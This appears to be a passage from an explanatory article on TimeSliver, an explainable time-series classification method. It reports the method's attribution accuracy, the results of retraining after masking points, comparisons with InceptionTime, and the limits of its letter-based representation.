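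TimeSliver's maps scored 0.94 to 0.99 AUPRC on the four artificial datasets, while the best rival method scored 0.67 to 0.96. For three real datasets, the researchers kept only the highest-ranked points, set the rest to zero and retrained four networks. TimeSliver had the best result each time, but by small margins. On the sleep recordings, accuracy averaged 84.0% across all the shares of points kept, against 83.2% for the best rival method.

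The same four types of network reached only 68% to 78% accuracy on the complete sleep recordings. Pandey and colleagues conclude that some stretches of the recordings had led the networks to the wrong class. The positions of the remaining points may also have revealed the class, since the program had chosen those points to support a particular class. If so, a map's score on the test would partly reflect how well it revealed the answer.

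TimeSliver had the highest mean accuracy on the 26 UEA datasets, but InceptionTime was 5.5 points better on motion and 6.4 points better on audio. In the explanation tests, TimeSliver correctly classified 72% of the sleep recordings and 88% of the FordA series, compared with 78% and 92% for an ordinary convolutional network.

TimeSliver does not keep readable words. Each letter stands for a single value, and only the share of each letter in a stretch counts, so "aabb" and "bbaa" look the same at that step. Information about order comes from the learned numbers, which have no readable names. The letters mainly keep large values from dominating the map. Using raw values instead on one artificial dataset lowered AUPRC from 0.94 to 0.66, but accuracy only from 0.93 to 0.91. A user sees which stretches supported or opposed the class, but has to look at the curve to work out what shape they share.
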